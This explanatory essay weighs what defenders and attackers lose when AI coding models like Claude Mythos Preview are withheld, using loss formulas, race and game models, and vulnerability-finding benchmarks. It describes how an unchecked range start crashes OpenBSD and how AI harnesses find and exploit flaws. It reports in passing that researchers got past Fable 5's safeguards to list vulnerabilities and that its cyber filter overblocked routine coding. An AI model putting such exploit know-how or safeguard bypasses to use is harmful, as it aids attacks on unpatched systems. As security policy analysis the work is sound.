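# What defenders and attackers lose when a strong coding model is withheld from everyone

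## Why a coding model may be withheld, and what counts as a loss

AI models that write and repair software have also become good at finding security flaws and working out how to exploit them. During 2026 this led developers and the US government to hold back or restrict several leading models, most of them Claude models from the American company Anthropic. A restriction keeps these skills from attackers, but also from people who would have used the model to write better code, check it, or repair it. Which side loses more depends a good deal on what each can still do with the models it has left.

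### One flaw in OpenBSD

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use to do harm. An exploit is working code, or a method, that uses a vulnerability to carry out an attack. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw.

OpenBSD, a free operating system known for its security, provided a small example of all three in the spring of 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, then an unreleased Anthropic model, found a bug in it that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain the bug in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. Computers that exchange data over the internet number every byte, and the receiving machine reports which ranges of bytes have arrived so that the sender can resend only what is missing. OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. For each new report, the code checked that the end of the range was valid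 but did not check the start. An attacker could therefore set the start to a number about two billion away from any byte in transit. Byte numbers wrap round at a fixed limit, like a car's odometer, and at that distance OpenBSD compares them incorrectly, so the start appeared to be both below the gap and above everything acknowledged so far. The system then deleted the only entry on its list, tried to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crashed.

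The missing check is the vulnerability. The exploit is a deliberately malformed message, which anyone able to connect to the machine could send repeatedly. The patch adds one condition that makes the system skip any report whose range starts too early. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, found the patch in OpenBSD's public code, where the surrounding lines are mostly 25 to 27 years old. OpenBSD published the fix on 25 March 2026 and listed it as a "reliability fix".

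A machine without that fix is as easy to crash as before, and may be easier, since anyone can now read the patch and see where the flaw was. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "patch gap" for the period when some machines still lack a published patch, and attributes a large share of real-world harm to flaws that are already public in this way.

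### Why coding skill brings flaw-finding with it

Carlini and colleagues found the OpenBSD flaw using Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary tool for programmers, rather than a special hacking tool. They put the program and its source code in an isolated environment and gave the model a paragraph that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. The model then read the code, guessed where it might fail, ran the program to test the guess, added debugging where needed, and wrote a report with a working demonstration.

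To repair code, a programmer has to see the difference between what it does and what its author meant it to do. A vulnerability is a difference of this kind that an outsider can trigger to do harm. A model that gets better at repair should therefore get better at spotting vulnerabilities too, and Carlini and colleagues report that this happened. Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for security work; the abilities "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy".

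This is a developer's account of its own training, which outsiders cannot easily check, but there is some other evidence for it. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI, a rival company, was finishing a similar model, also for a small set of companies only. The two skills have also proved hard to separate in practice. When Anthropic tightened the filter on a later model in June to stop it from listing vulnerabilities, the new filter also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Part of that may be because the filter is crude, but if debugging and flaw-finding looked very different, a filter should be able to separate them more easily.

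Building exploits is a partly separate skill from finding vulnerabilities. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest Claude model on general sale in April, was already good at finding vulnerabilities, but Carlini and colleagues put its success rate at developing exploits on its own near zero. Mythos Preview could do both. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that its ability to build exploits was one of Anthropic's main reasons for limiting the model, and that this worried them more than its ability to find flaws. General progress in coding improves both skills, but not necessarily at the same time or by the same amount, so a new model can improve attackers' abilities more than defenders', or the reverse.

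### Three forms of access

Since the developer cannot simply leave the dangerous skill out, what remains to decide is who may use the model and for what.

Withholding a model from everyone means that no one outside the developer can use it, though the developer's staff may still have access. Under selective access, only vetted organisations can use it. Under guarded release, anyone can use it, but safeguards block or divert requests flagged as dangerous.

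News reports often say that a company "holds" or "withholds" a model, such as Mythos Preview, when they mean that it gave only selected groups access. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme that gave Mythos Preview to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The programme was meant to let these groups begin securing the most important systems before models with similar skill became widely available. Willison, who was not given access, called that "a reasonable trade-off".

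Guarded release came in June with Claude Fable 5. Classifiers, which are separate AI systems, screen what users ask for, and when they detect a request about cybersecurity, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic said at the launch that diversions of all kinds occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. But those sessions include much of the work a security team would want the model for, because the classifiers also stop ambiguous requests such as a search for vulnerabilities. The Glasswing partners received the same underlying model, with the cyber safeguards lifted, under the name Claude Mythos 5, so one model can be on guarded release and selective access at once.

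The main episodes of 2026 were these:

- 7 April: Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and limits it to vetted partners.
- 9 June: Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards, and Mythos 5 to its partners.
- 12 June to 1 July: Anthropic switches Fable 5 off for everyone after a US export-control order; Mythos 5 goes off too, and some US organisations get it back from 26 June.
- 30 November: Anthropic announces a delay of at least six weeks to its next model and, separately, a pause in general releases.

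The last entry covers two decisions that are easy to confuse, a delay and a pause. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports the six weeks as a delay to pretraining, the first big stage in making a model, which moved from November to January. Models already on sale stayed on sale. The next model will presumably reach both attackers and defenders later, but on 30 November there was no finished model to withhold. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved. Johnson's headline merges the two decisions, but the pause does keep models from the public and has no six-week limit.

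Governments have also pushed for selective access. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners around the time it lifted the order against Anthropic.

### What counts as a loss

When a model is withheld, people use another, so they lose only what they would have achieved with the withheld model beyond what they achieve with the next-best one, meaning the strongest model they can still use during the delay. Counting everything the withheld model can do as a loss usually overstates the loss by a lot. Suppose a software team would find 30 flaws in its code with the withheld model and 20 with the next-best one. Withholding the model means the team finds 10 fewer flaws.

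The next-best model differs from user to user. Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available during the June shutdown, as Fortune (2026) reported, so a company that used only Claude could fall back on it. Others could turn to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or to Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A bank whose rules allow only one supplier has fewer options than a freelance programmer. Attackers' choices also differ, and one who fears that an American company will notice and ban the account may prefer an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run unsupervised, even if it is weaker.

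The gain also varies by task and can be zero. The June order followed a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several vulnerabilities. Anthropic then gave other models the same task and found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities, so neither defenders nor attackers lost anything on these when Fable 5 became unavailable.

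Some people would not have used the withheld model anyway. Carlini and colleagues estimated in April that companies and projects that had never tried using AI to look for security flaws could probably find "many hundreds of vulnerabilities" with models already on sale. Such a company has a serious security problem, but withholding Mythos Preview did not cause it.

Defenders can use a coding model for three different jobs. It can review existing code for flaws, as in the OpenBSD case. It can help with patching, which includes sorting real reports from false ones, reproducing the fault and drafting the fix. It can also write new code with fewer flaws. A model may be far ahead of its rivals at one of these jobs and barely ahead at another, so a single figure for the defenders' loss would hide how the loss differs between jobs.

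The loss also depends on who the defender is. Software makers own their code and can do all three jobs. A hospital or bank that only runs the software mostly cannot change it and has to wait for the maker's patch. It might still use a strong model to find badly configured systems or to move off old ones, both of which Carlini and colleagues suggest, but much of its loss comes from receiving its supplier's patches later than it would have if the supplier had the model.

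Volunteer maintainers look after much of the open-source software that the other two groups depend on, and they receive flaw reports whether they want them or not. Willison collected remarks from maintainers of large projects, paid and unpaid, at the time of the April announcement. Greg Kroah-Hartman of the Linux kernel said that AI-written reports had been obvious junk until about a month earlier but were now real. Daniel Stenberg of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, was spending hours a day on them. If other people get a model that is better at finding flaws, maintainers will have more reports to handle. The model could also help them sort the reports and fix the flaws, but maintainers without access go without that help while the reports keep coming.

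### Two opposing intuitions

Many people's first reaction is that withholding a model hurts only defenders, because attackers will switch to another one. Attackers ignore licence terms and company policy, and they need only one way in, while defenders have to close all of them. The June tests fit this view. So does an argument from sceptics, reported by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks and its launch led to no catastrophe. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, who expected open-weight models to catch up at finding bugs in "something like six months".

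Defenders can switch to other models too. If those models are good enough that attackers lose nothing, then defenders who use them ought to lose nothing either. To show that only defenders lose, one has to show that the withheld model offers defenders a large gain and attackers a small one, or that defenders are much worse at switching. The first looked doubtful in April, since the biggest improvement was in building exploits. The June tests can't settle it, because they covered only the flaws in one report, and Anthropic, which ran them, wanted the order lifted. Stamos thought Glasswing "really necessary" and gave the six-month lead as his reason for using it.

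The opposite view is that defenders lose little, because few of them would have started using the model in time. Large organisations need months to approve a new tool, connect it to their systems and train people on it. If a company would have taken six months to adopt a model, it is hard to see what it loses when the model arrives six weeks late. Carlini and colleagues give this view some support. They write that people need time to learn and adopt these tools, and that Anthropic's own researchers were "still figuring it out". However, they advised people to start practising at once on the models already available, to be ready for the stronger ones.

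That advice points to one weakness in the argument. If the six months of preparation can begin only when the model arrives, a six-week delay leaves the company protected six weeks later. The other weakness is that some companies matter more than others. Anthropic described the systems its few dozen Glasswing participants look after as "a very large portion of the world's shared cyberattack surface". If organisations like those also adopt quickly, the loss to everyone who runs their software can be large even if the average company is as slow as the intuition supposes.

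## How to set the two losses against each other

Besides switching and slow adoption, which the two intuitions are about, the size of the loss depends on what the use is worth and how much of the model's output ever takes effect.

### A formula for each side

For defenders and attackers alike,

loss = v × g × c × E

- v is the value of a month of full use of the withheld model, if everything it produced took effect. For attackers, v is the harm they would do to others in such a month.
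- g, the capability gain, is the share of that output which the next-best model could not supply. For the software team that would find 30 flaws rather than 20, g is one third.
- c, the conversion rate, is the share of the output that ends as installed protection or, for attackers, as successful attacks.
- E, the lost use, is the number of months of full use that the side forgoes because of the delay.

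On cyber grounds alone, a delay pays if the attackers' loss is larger than the defenders'.

The closest published measure to g is "efficacy uplift", which *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) defines as an attack's probability of success with AI divided by its probability of success without it. A model can have high efficacy uplift and still have a small g, because attackers who lose it switch to the next-best model instead of working without AI. If the withheld model triples their chance of success and the next-best model multiplies it by 2.5, g is only about 0.17.

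There is some reason to expect c and E to differ between the two sides. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the lack of standard quality checks for AI tools makes it hard for defenders in critical sectors to adopt them, while attackers have no such problem. Defenders are therefore slower to start. Bono (2026) says in *The Adversarial Discount* that defenders have to turn each discovered flaw into a change that doesn't break the system or take it offline, while attackers can adapt as they go. This lowers the defenders' c, but the attackers' c is also well below 1 because, as Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, they still have to choose a target, get in, stay in and avoid notice.

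### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer delays a model by 1.5 months, and that v is 100 and c is 0.2 for both attackers and defenders. Attackers would have used the model fully from the first day, so their E is 1.5. Defenders would have adopted it slowly, and their E is 0.39, as if about a quarter of them had lost the full 1.5 months and the rest had lost nothing. These numbers and the gains in the table are invented.

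| Case | Defenders' g | Attackers' g | Defenders' loss | Attackers' loss | Does delay pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor substitutes for both | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.34 | 9 | Yes |
| Good substitutes for attackers only | 0.3 | 0.05 | 2.34 | 1.5 | No |
| Good substitutes for both | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 1.5 | Yes |

In the first case, the defenders lose 100 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.39 = 2.34, and the attackers lose 100 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 1.5 = 9. If only the attackers can find a good substitute, their loss falls to 1.5, which is less than the defenders' loss, so the delay does more harm than good. If the defenders can use that substitute too, both losses shrink by the same factor and the delay is worthwhile again.

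So substitution counts against a delay only if attackers can switch more easily than defenders, and in this example much more easily. With v and c equal, the delay stops being worthwhile once the attackers' g falls below 26% (0.39/1.5) of the defenders' g. If the defenders' g is 0.3, the attackers' g would have to be below about 0.08.

The other factors can reverse the answer too. In the first case, cutting the attackers' c from 0.2 to 0.05 reduces their loss to 2.25, slightly less than the defenders'. I set v equal on both sides for convenience, and I know of no good reason why the value of a month of successful defence should exactly equal the harm done by a month of successful attack.

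### When both sides look for the same flaw

The two losses can be added up separately if attackers and defenders work on different flaws. Often they look for the same ones, and then it matters who reaches a flaw first. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, give a simple model of this race. They write about defending AI systems, but the arithmetic is the same for ordinary software. If attackers find flaws at a constant rate a, and defenders find and neutralise them at a constant rate d, the attackers win with probability a / (a + d). When the rates are equal, that probability is one half, and doubling both rates doesn't change it.

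The invented example can also be worked out as a race of this kind. Suppose full use of the withheld model gives a rate of 1. In the first case, the next-best model gives both sides a rate of 0.7, so attackers win 50% of the races during the delay. If the developer releases the model instead, attackers move to 1 while the slow defenders average about 0.78, and attackers win 56%. In the second case, attackers already work at 0.95 without the model, and release lowers their share of wins from 58% to 56%. In the third, release raises it from 50% to 51%. The race and the formula give the same answer about when delay is better than release, but the stakes look much smaller in the race than in a comparison of 9 with 2.34.

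It is uncertain how often attackers and defenders find the same flaws. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) tested whether ten cheap models could find 95 published flaws that their security firm, AISLE, had already found in eight open-source projects with its AI analyser. The best model found 65 of them in four attempts. Of the successes, 62% came up in only some of the four identical attempts, so two people running the same model on the same code can easily find different flaws.

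The researchers told each model which files to examine, which made the search easier than a real one, and they chose flaws that an AI system had already found. The overlap looks smaller for harder flaws. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) also gave each model the right file, but GPT-5.5 found only two of six flaws linked to Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. The sample is very small, and the study could not separate a model's skill from the effects of its tools and search budget. Still, the two results together suggest that a delay barely changes the race between defenders and attackers to find easier flaws, and mostly postpones the race to find hard ones.

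Withholding the model postpones the danger because flaws persist. If nobody finds a flaw during the six weeks, attackers can still find it when the model comes out. The delay has some value because attackers lose six weeks of using the flaw, but the danger is gone only if somebody has fixed it in the meantime. Withholding the model from everyone takes away one way to fix the flaw.

### Finding and patching as separate limits

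A single conversion rate also ignores the limit on how many bugs a team can patch. Suppose a team receives 20 real reports a month and can patch four, so c is 0.2. If a stronger model raises the number of reports to 30, the team can still patch only four, so c falls to 0.13 and ten more reports go unpatched each month. With c fixed at 0.2, the formula would wrongly predict two extra patches.

*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) works this out for a company that has limited repair capacity and gets worse at sorting reports when overloaded, and concludes that faster discovery alone is not an adequate defence. Sistany (2026), in *After Cheap Discovery*, likewise argues that the limit has moved from finding flaws to what happens after someone records them, and warns that the list of known, unfixed flaws is valuable. If so, losing only a better flaw-finder may do defenders little harm,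 but losing help with patches could do them much more.

In *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) use the mathematics of waiting lines to model what happens when both attackers and defenders speed up. They treat open vulnerabilities as a queue that each flaw leaves when someone patches or exploits it. In their illustration, five flaws arrive per unit of time and attackers exploit 2.06 of them. If AI makes arrivals, attacks and patches four times faster, the average queue length stays the same, but exploits rise to 8.24 per unit of time. If only defenders lack the speed-up, exploits reach 13.23.

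The first increase is less alarming than it looks, because flaws also arrive four times as fast and attackers exploit the same 41% of them as before. When defenders have no AI, the share is 66%. Whether the equal speed-up does lasting harm depends on whether new flaws keep arriving at that rate. With a fixed stock of old bugs, it would only make the same exploits happen sooner.

Yun and colleagues also examined 4,410 real flaws from 260 open-source projects and found that very long repair times were much more common than a constant daily chance of repair would produce. Long delays matter in the main version of the model in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026), because each attacker on a flaw attracts others, and the number of attackers can grow exponentially until the flaw is patched. The expected number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if this growth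 rate is lower than both the defenders' discovery rate and their spare patching rate, which is their patching capacity minus the rate at which new flaws arrive.

In their example, the attackers' growth rate is 0.15, discovery runs at 0.25 and spare patching at 0.20, and the average flaw is exploited 34 times. Doubling AI's contribution on both sides raises attackers' growth to 0.55, discovery to 0.50 and spare patching to 1.20. Discovery is now slower than attackers' growth, so the expected number of exploits is infinite. This is partly a result of letting the number of attackers grow for ever, which can't happen with a real flaw. The example still shows that the slower of the two defensive steps sets the limit, and that a new model can change which step is slower.

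Repair can also reduce the time a system spends compromised without preventing any break-ins, a benefit that a count of successful attacks would miss. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's numerical cases, the probability of compromise is 0.58 whether the defender can invest in discovery alone or in both discovery and repair, but being able to invest in repair cuts the expected time under compromise from 0.58 to 0.25 units.

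### A game between a lab, a defender and an attacker

Two papers from 2026 model the release decision mathematically. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) describes a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the others respond. The lab moves first by choosing who gets a new AI model and when. It can release the model to the public at once, give the defender a head start of some number of weeks, or withhold it from everyone for the whole game. A defender and an attacker then compete over one to three flaws.

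Each round lasts a week, and each player attempts one step per round. The defender has to detect a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The attacker has to detect the flaw and build an exploit, or wait for the patch and work backwards from it. Each attempt succeeds with a probability set by the player's AI model, except shipping, which always works. Once the attacker has an exploit, each week of using it does one unit of damage, reduced by the share of machines that have installed the patch. That share grows steadily from zero to 100% over nine weeks, in line with an industry average of 63 days to fix a flaw.

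The defender's extra steps drive the result. A step with success probability p takes 1/p weeks on average, so the paper's own estimates give these times for a single flaw:

| Who has which model | Attacker has an exploit after | Defender ships a patch after |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender has Mythos Preview | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

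When both sides get the stronger model, both work faster, but the attacker's lead doubles from about a week and a half to three weeks. The patch comes out first if only the defender gets the model.

In the full game, the defender's welfare is −13.22 when both sides have Mythos Preview and −9.47 when the attacker has only Opus 4.6. Welfare is measured in weeks of damage from one wholly unpatched flaw, with a small deduction for the defender's effort. The share of rounds with attacks falls from 0.34 to 0.26. With two flaws, the lab does best by giving the defender a 24-week head start.

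The success probabilities are the weak point. Landolt and colleagues could not observe them, so they asked GPT-5.1 to play five security experts and estimate them from published benchmarks. They varied the estimates according to how far the five disagreed, and a head start remained the best choice in 80% to 95% of the draws, depending on which pair of models they compared. But five personas of one language model can easily share a mistake that their disagreement won't reveal.

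The case against withholding the model from everyone is weaker than the case for giving the defender a head start. Withholding leaves both sides with the older model, but upgrading both from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview helped the defender only slightly, raising welfare from −13.79 to −13.22. The lab also loses 0.05 for each week it keeps the model from the attacker, or 2.4 over the full 48 weeks. Nobody has measured that loss; the researchers tried a range of values and picked one. The choice between public release and withholding from everyone probably depends heavily on that value.

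The lab in this game also could not withhold a model from everyone for six weeks and then release it, as in the worked example. The game assumes that the defender starts using a new model immediately and that the attacker cannot get an equivalent from another company. Both assumptions make a head start look better than it would be if defenders were slow and attackers could get a similar model elsewhere.

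### Who can get a substitute, and how soon

Commey's paper on open-weight release deals with that last assumption. It compares four policies: controlled access through the developer, a head start for selected defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with hardly any restrictions. A social planner chooses between them on behalf of everyone. The choice affects a broad population of defenders, sophisticated attackers who can steal, copy or buy an equivalent model, and opportunistic attackers who use whatever is easy to get.

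Under controlled access, defenders and sophisticated attackers each wait a random time for an adequate substitute, which they find at a constant rate λ per year that can differ between the two groups. If the model would add q to a group's capability, release adds q × e^(−λt) on average at time t, because e^(−λt) is the expected share of the group that would still lack a substitute. If q is the same for both groups, release helps the slower group more. If attackers find substitutes faster than defenders, restriction gives attackers an advantage in access.

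Release can also help attackers more than defenders. In one of Commey's examples, attackers have a λ of 0.2 and defenders 1.5, and after a year release adds 3.7 times as much to attackers as to defenders. Release can favor attackers even when their λ is the higher one, if the model is much more useful to them.

The difference in how fast attackers and defenders find substitutes may hardly matter over a short delay. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 per year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which means average waits of about 13 and 17 months. After six weeks, only 11% of the attackers and 8% of the defenders would have found an adequate substitute. Substitution could decide which side loses more in that time only if the rates were several times higher, or if the models already on sale were nearly as good as the withheld one.

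The same approach gives the chance that a head start does its job, meaning that the selected defenders have protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before public release. If defenders deploy at rate μ and the head start lasts τ years, the probability is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is the attackers' rate. With Commey's illustrative μ of 2.5, a six-week head start succeeds about 25% of the time and Landolt and colleagues' 168 days about 58%. With slow deployment (μ = 0.5) and fast attackers (λ = 4), even a full year succeeds only 11% of the time.

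Commey's overall ranking is less informative because the inputs are assumptions. With the baseline inputs, a head start is slightly ahead of open weights with safeguards. Across 2,048 combinations of inputs, open weights with safeguards rank first in 43.6%, a head start in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and nearly unrestricted weights in 6.8%. These shares are not probabilities, as Commey says, and they depend heavily on the ranges chosen for the inputs. Controlled access ranks first in 7.7% of the combinations with narrow ranges and 32.3% with wide ones.

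The formula omits benefits outside security, such as privacy, competition and local control, which Commey's welfare measure includes. In that measure, controlled access comes out best in 31.5% of the combinations when the assumed benefits of wider access are in the lowest quarter of their range, but in only 6.5% when they are in the highest. Going from slow to fast substitution by attackers lowers the share less, from 25.3% to 12.9%. The formula also omits all the ordinary programming that people would have done with the model. In the third case of the worked example, the delay has a net gain of only 1.11 units, which a modest loss of everyday work would cancel.

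Some of this does not apply to closed models. A developer can switch off a hosted model, as Anthropic did in June, but cannot recall weights that people have downloaded, so Commey's one-time loss for irreversible release mostly does not apply to hosted models. Sophisticated attackers can strip the safeguards from open weights, but on a hosted model they have to get around them and risk losing the account. The four policies also do not include withholding a model from everyone.

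The need to treat attackers as more than one group does carry over. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the attackers' v of 100 consists of 60 from sophisticated attackers with a g of 0.05 and 40 from opportunists with a g of 0.3. With c at 0.2 and E at 1.5, their losses are 0.9 and 3.6. The total of 4.5 exceeds the slow defenders' 2.34, so the delay is worthwhile even though the most capable attackers lose little. If the opportunists would have been too slow to use the model, or safeguards would have stopped them anyway, most of that benefit disappears.

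Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured:

- how long sophisticated attackers need to get an adequate substitute;
- how long different kinds of defenders need, at what cost, and whether they may legally use it;
- how long it takes to get from access to tested, installed protection;
- how many attackers only an easy public release would enable, and how much harm they would do;
- how much extra defence comes from wider participation, and how cheaply each side turns capability into results;
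- how often a provider's safeguards block legitimate security work, how long an exemption takes, and whether sensitive evidence can stay in the defender's hands.

All six matter for closed models too, though the fourth will usually be smaller under guarded release than with open weights. The first two largely determine g, and the third affects both c and E. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) shows how public records could help with the third by comparing published vulnerabilities at Glasswing firms with those at other firms, before and after April 2026. One measure is the number of days between a vendor reserving a public identifier for a flaw and publishing it. This covers the period when the vendor knows about the flaw and the public does not, but it ends before customers install the patch.

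## How many more flaws a stronger model finds

Of the three defensive jobs, reviewing existing code has the most published results, and they vary widely. At face value, Mozilla's experience with Mythos Preview implies a capability gain (g) above 0.9, while that of curl's maintainers suggests a gain near zero. Much of the difference comes from the tools used with the model, how long people ran it, and how thoroughly others had already searched the code.

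### How an AI review works

A review of a large program usually runs inside a harness, which is software that hands a model small tasks, gives it tools and collects the results. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that took part in Glasswing, describes its own harness in *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026). The work goes roughly like this:

1. Choose targets. One agent reads the whole project and writes a list of tasks, each pairing one kind of attack with one part of the code.
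2. Read the code and form a suspicion. About fifty agents do this at once, each on its own task.
3. Test the suspicion. The agent writes code that should trigger the flaw, compiles it and runs it. If nothing happens, it revises its guess and tries again.
4. Discard false alarms. A second agent with different instructions tries to disprove the finding. Others merge duplicates and check whether input from outside can actually reach the flaw.

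Cloudflare first used an ordinary coding agent to search whole projects for flaws. The company estimated that one session on a 100,000-line project usefully covered perhaps 0.1% of the places worth checking.

A stronger model probably matters least in the first step, because ordinary software can do much of the preparation. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, tested four models with a bare prompt and then with a detailed prompt that included a map of how the program's functions call each other. The better preparation raised the severity-weighted yield of flaws by 86% for Gemma 4 31B, a small open-weight model, by 36% for the mid-sized GLM-5.1 and by 20% for the cheap but strong Composer-2.5. For GPT-5.5 it added 2%, which is within the noise. The prompt and the map changed together, so the experiment doesn't show which helped, but a team that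 has to use a weaker model can evidently recover part of the loss.

Cloudflare saw the clearest improvement in the third step. Other leading models in the same harness found "a fair number of the same underlying bugs" and described them well, but often stopped without showing that an attacker could use them. Mythos Preview wrote the proof and ran it. This also speeds up the fourth step, because a reviewer can accept or dismiss a finding much faster when it comes with a working demonstration. A simple count of flaws therefore understates the gain for a team that is short of reviewers. But Cloudflare had used Mythos Preview to adapt the harness to that model's strengths, which put the other models at a disadvantage, and it didn't report how many of the same bugs the other models found.

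### The tenfold results

The best-known large result comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox 148, while Mythos Preview found 271 that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150, about twelve times as many. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. A high rating means that normal browsing could trigger the flaw, but Mozilla generally doesn't build an exploit to check whether an attacker could use it.

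Both the model and the search method changed between the two searches. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, Anthropic sent a first set of flaws in February, and Mozilla built its own harness only after fixing them. Its engineers tuned the harness with Opus 4.6, spread the work over many virtual machines, and switched to Mythos Preview when they got access. Mozilla credits both more capable models and much better techniques for using them.

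The same account allows a somewhat fairer comparison, between models run with the same tools. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026. Besides the 271, about 37 came from its harness running Mythos Preview but went into other releases, and about 37 more came from the same harness running other models. Mythos Preview therefore found about eight times as many bugs as the other models. But nobody has published how many scans each model got, and a team with a new and better model will naturally use it for most of its scans. Mythos Preview also had a disadvantage, because some of the easier flaws in the code had already been found with earlier models and fixed.

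A twelvefold difference would make g about 0.92. If better tools and more scanning account for a factor of four, which is only a guess, the model accounts for the remaining factor of three and g falls to about 0.68, which would still be a large gain.

Cloudflare's result is harder to use because there is no matching count for an older model. Anthropic reported in May that Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical in severity, with a false-alarm rate that Cloudflare's team considered better than that of human testers. Anthropic also wrote that several partners had reported finding bugs more than ten times faster, but it did not name them or say what they had used before. A company that had hardly tried AI review would have seen a big jump with almost any recent model.

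### Can cheap models find the same flaws?

Two days after the April announcement, the security firm AISLE was defending a test that seemed to show the opposite. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, had tested small, cheap models on some of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. One was in FreeBSD, another free operating system, where a function copies up to 400 bytes of login data from a network message into a space with 96 bytes left, without checking the length. Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight models he tested spotted this flaw, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens (word fragments).

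Fort had isolated the faulty function and told the models what it was for. Even with that help, the OpenBSD flaw was harder. Only GPT-OSS-120b recovered the whole chain of reasoning, and another model described the code as "robust to such scenarios". The help was considerable, since Fort gives "consider wraparound behavior" as an example of the hints in the prompts, and wraparound, the odometer effect, is the core of that bug.

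A reader then pointed out that one of the models still reported a flaw in the FreeBSD function after the patch. AISLE ran the patched function through several models three times each. GPT-OSS-120b correctly called it safe every time, but GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 wrongly reported a flaw every time. A reviewer has little reason to trust a model that calls the code vulnerable both before and after the patch, so the "eight out of eight" result is weaker evidence than it sounds.

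Two other companies repeated the exercise but gave the models less help. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) gave five public models the whole file and simply asked them to find the vulnerability, then tried again with just the function. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* had the model divide the whole file into pieces and sent a separate agent to each one.

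| Test | What the model received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort | The function, with context and hints | 8 of 8 models | 1 of 8 fully, 1 partly |
| Semgrep | The function | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in every run | Opus 4.6 got most of it in every run; Gemini 3.1 Pro never did |
| Semgrep | The whole file | GPT-5.4 in 2 of 8 runs; no other model as its main finding | One partial success in 40 runs |
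| Vidoc Security | The whole file, which the model divided up itself | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in 3 of 3 runs | Opus 4.6 in 3 of 3 runs; GPT-5.4 in none |

The companies' results are more consistent with each other than their conclusions are. Opus 4.6 did badly when it had to read a whole file at once and well when it was made to look at each function in turn, and a harness can make it do this automatically. With such a harness, there is little difference between the models on the FreeBSD flaw, but there is still a gap on the OpenBSD flaw and on two others that Vidoc Security tried. Those two were in the video software FFmpeg and the encryption library wolfSSL, and both public models had only partial success with them.

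All of these tests began with the right file, but the FreeBSD kernel has about 35,000 files. Vidoc Security puts the cost at under $30 a file, so searching the whole kernel that way could cost up to about a million dollars. Fort's follow-up, *System Over Model*, describes a simple scanner that showed every file in the kernel to GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model, and had the same model filter the results. The scan took ten hours and, together with a scan of OpenBSD and all the test runs, cost less than $100.

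Hundreds of findings passed the filter. Fort's team examined the top 30 to 40 more closely, and a number of them were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one bug and prepared to commit the fix, and the project's security team began investigating a memory error about 26 years old. False alarms on the patched function fell to one in 18 runs across six models, probably because this scanner checks each suspected flaw several times.

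So a cheap model can find real, unknown flaws across an entire operating system, but the simple scanner reliably caught only a handful of the 15 OpenSSL vulnerabilities that AISLE had found with its full product. Fort expects it to miss many complex logical bugs. The follow-up does not report that it rediscovered the OpenBSD showcase flaw.

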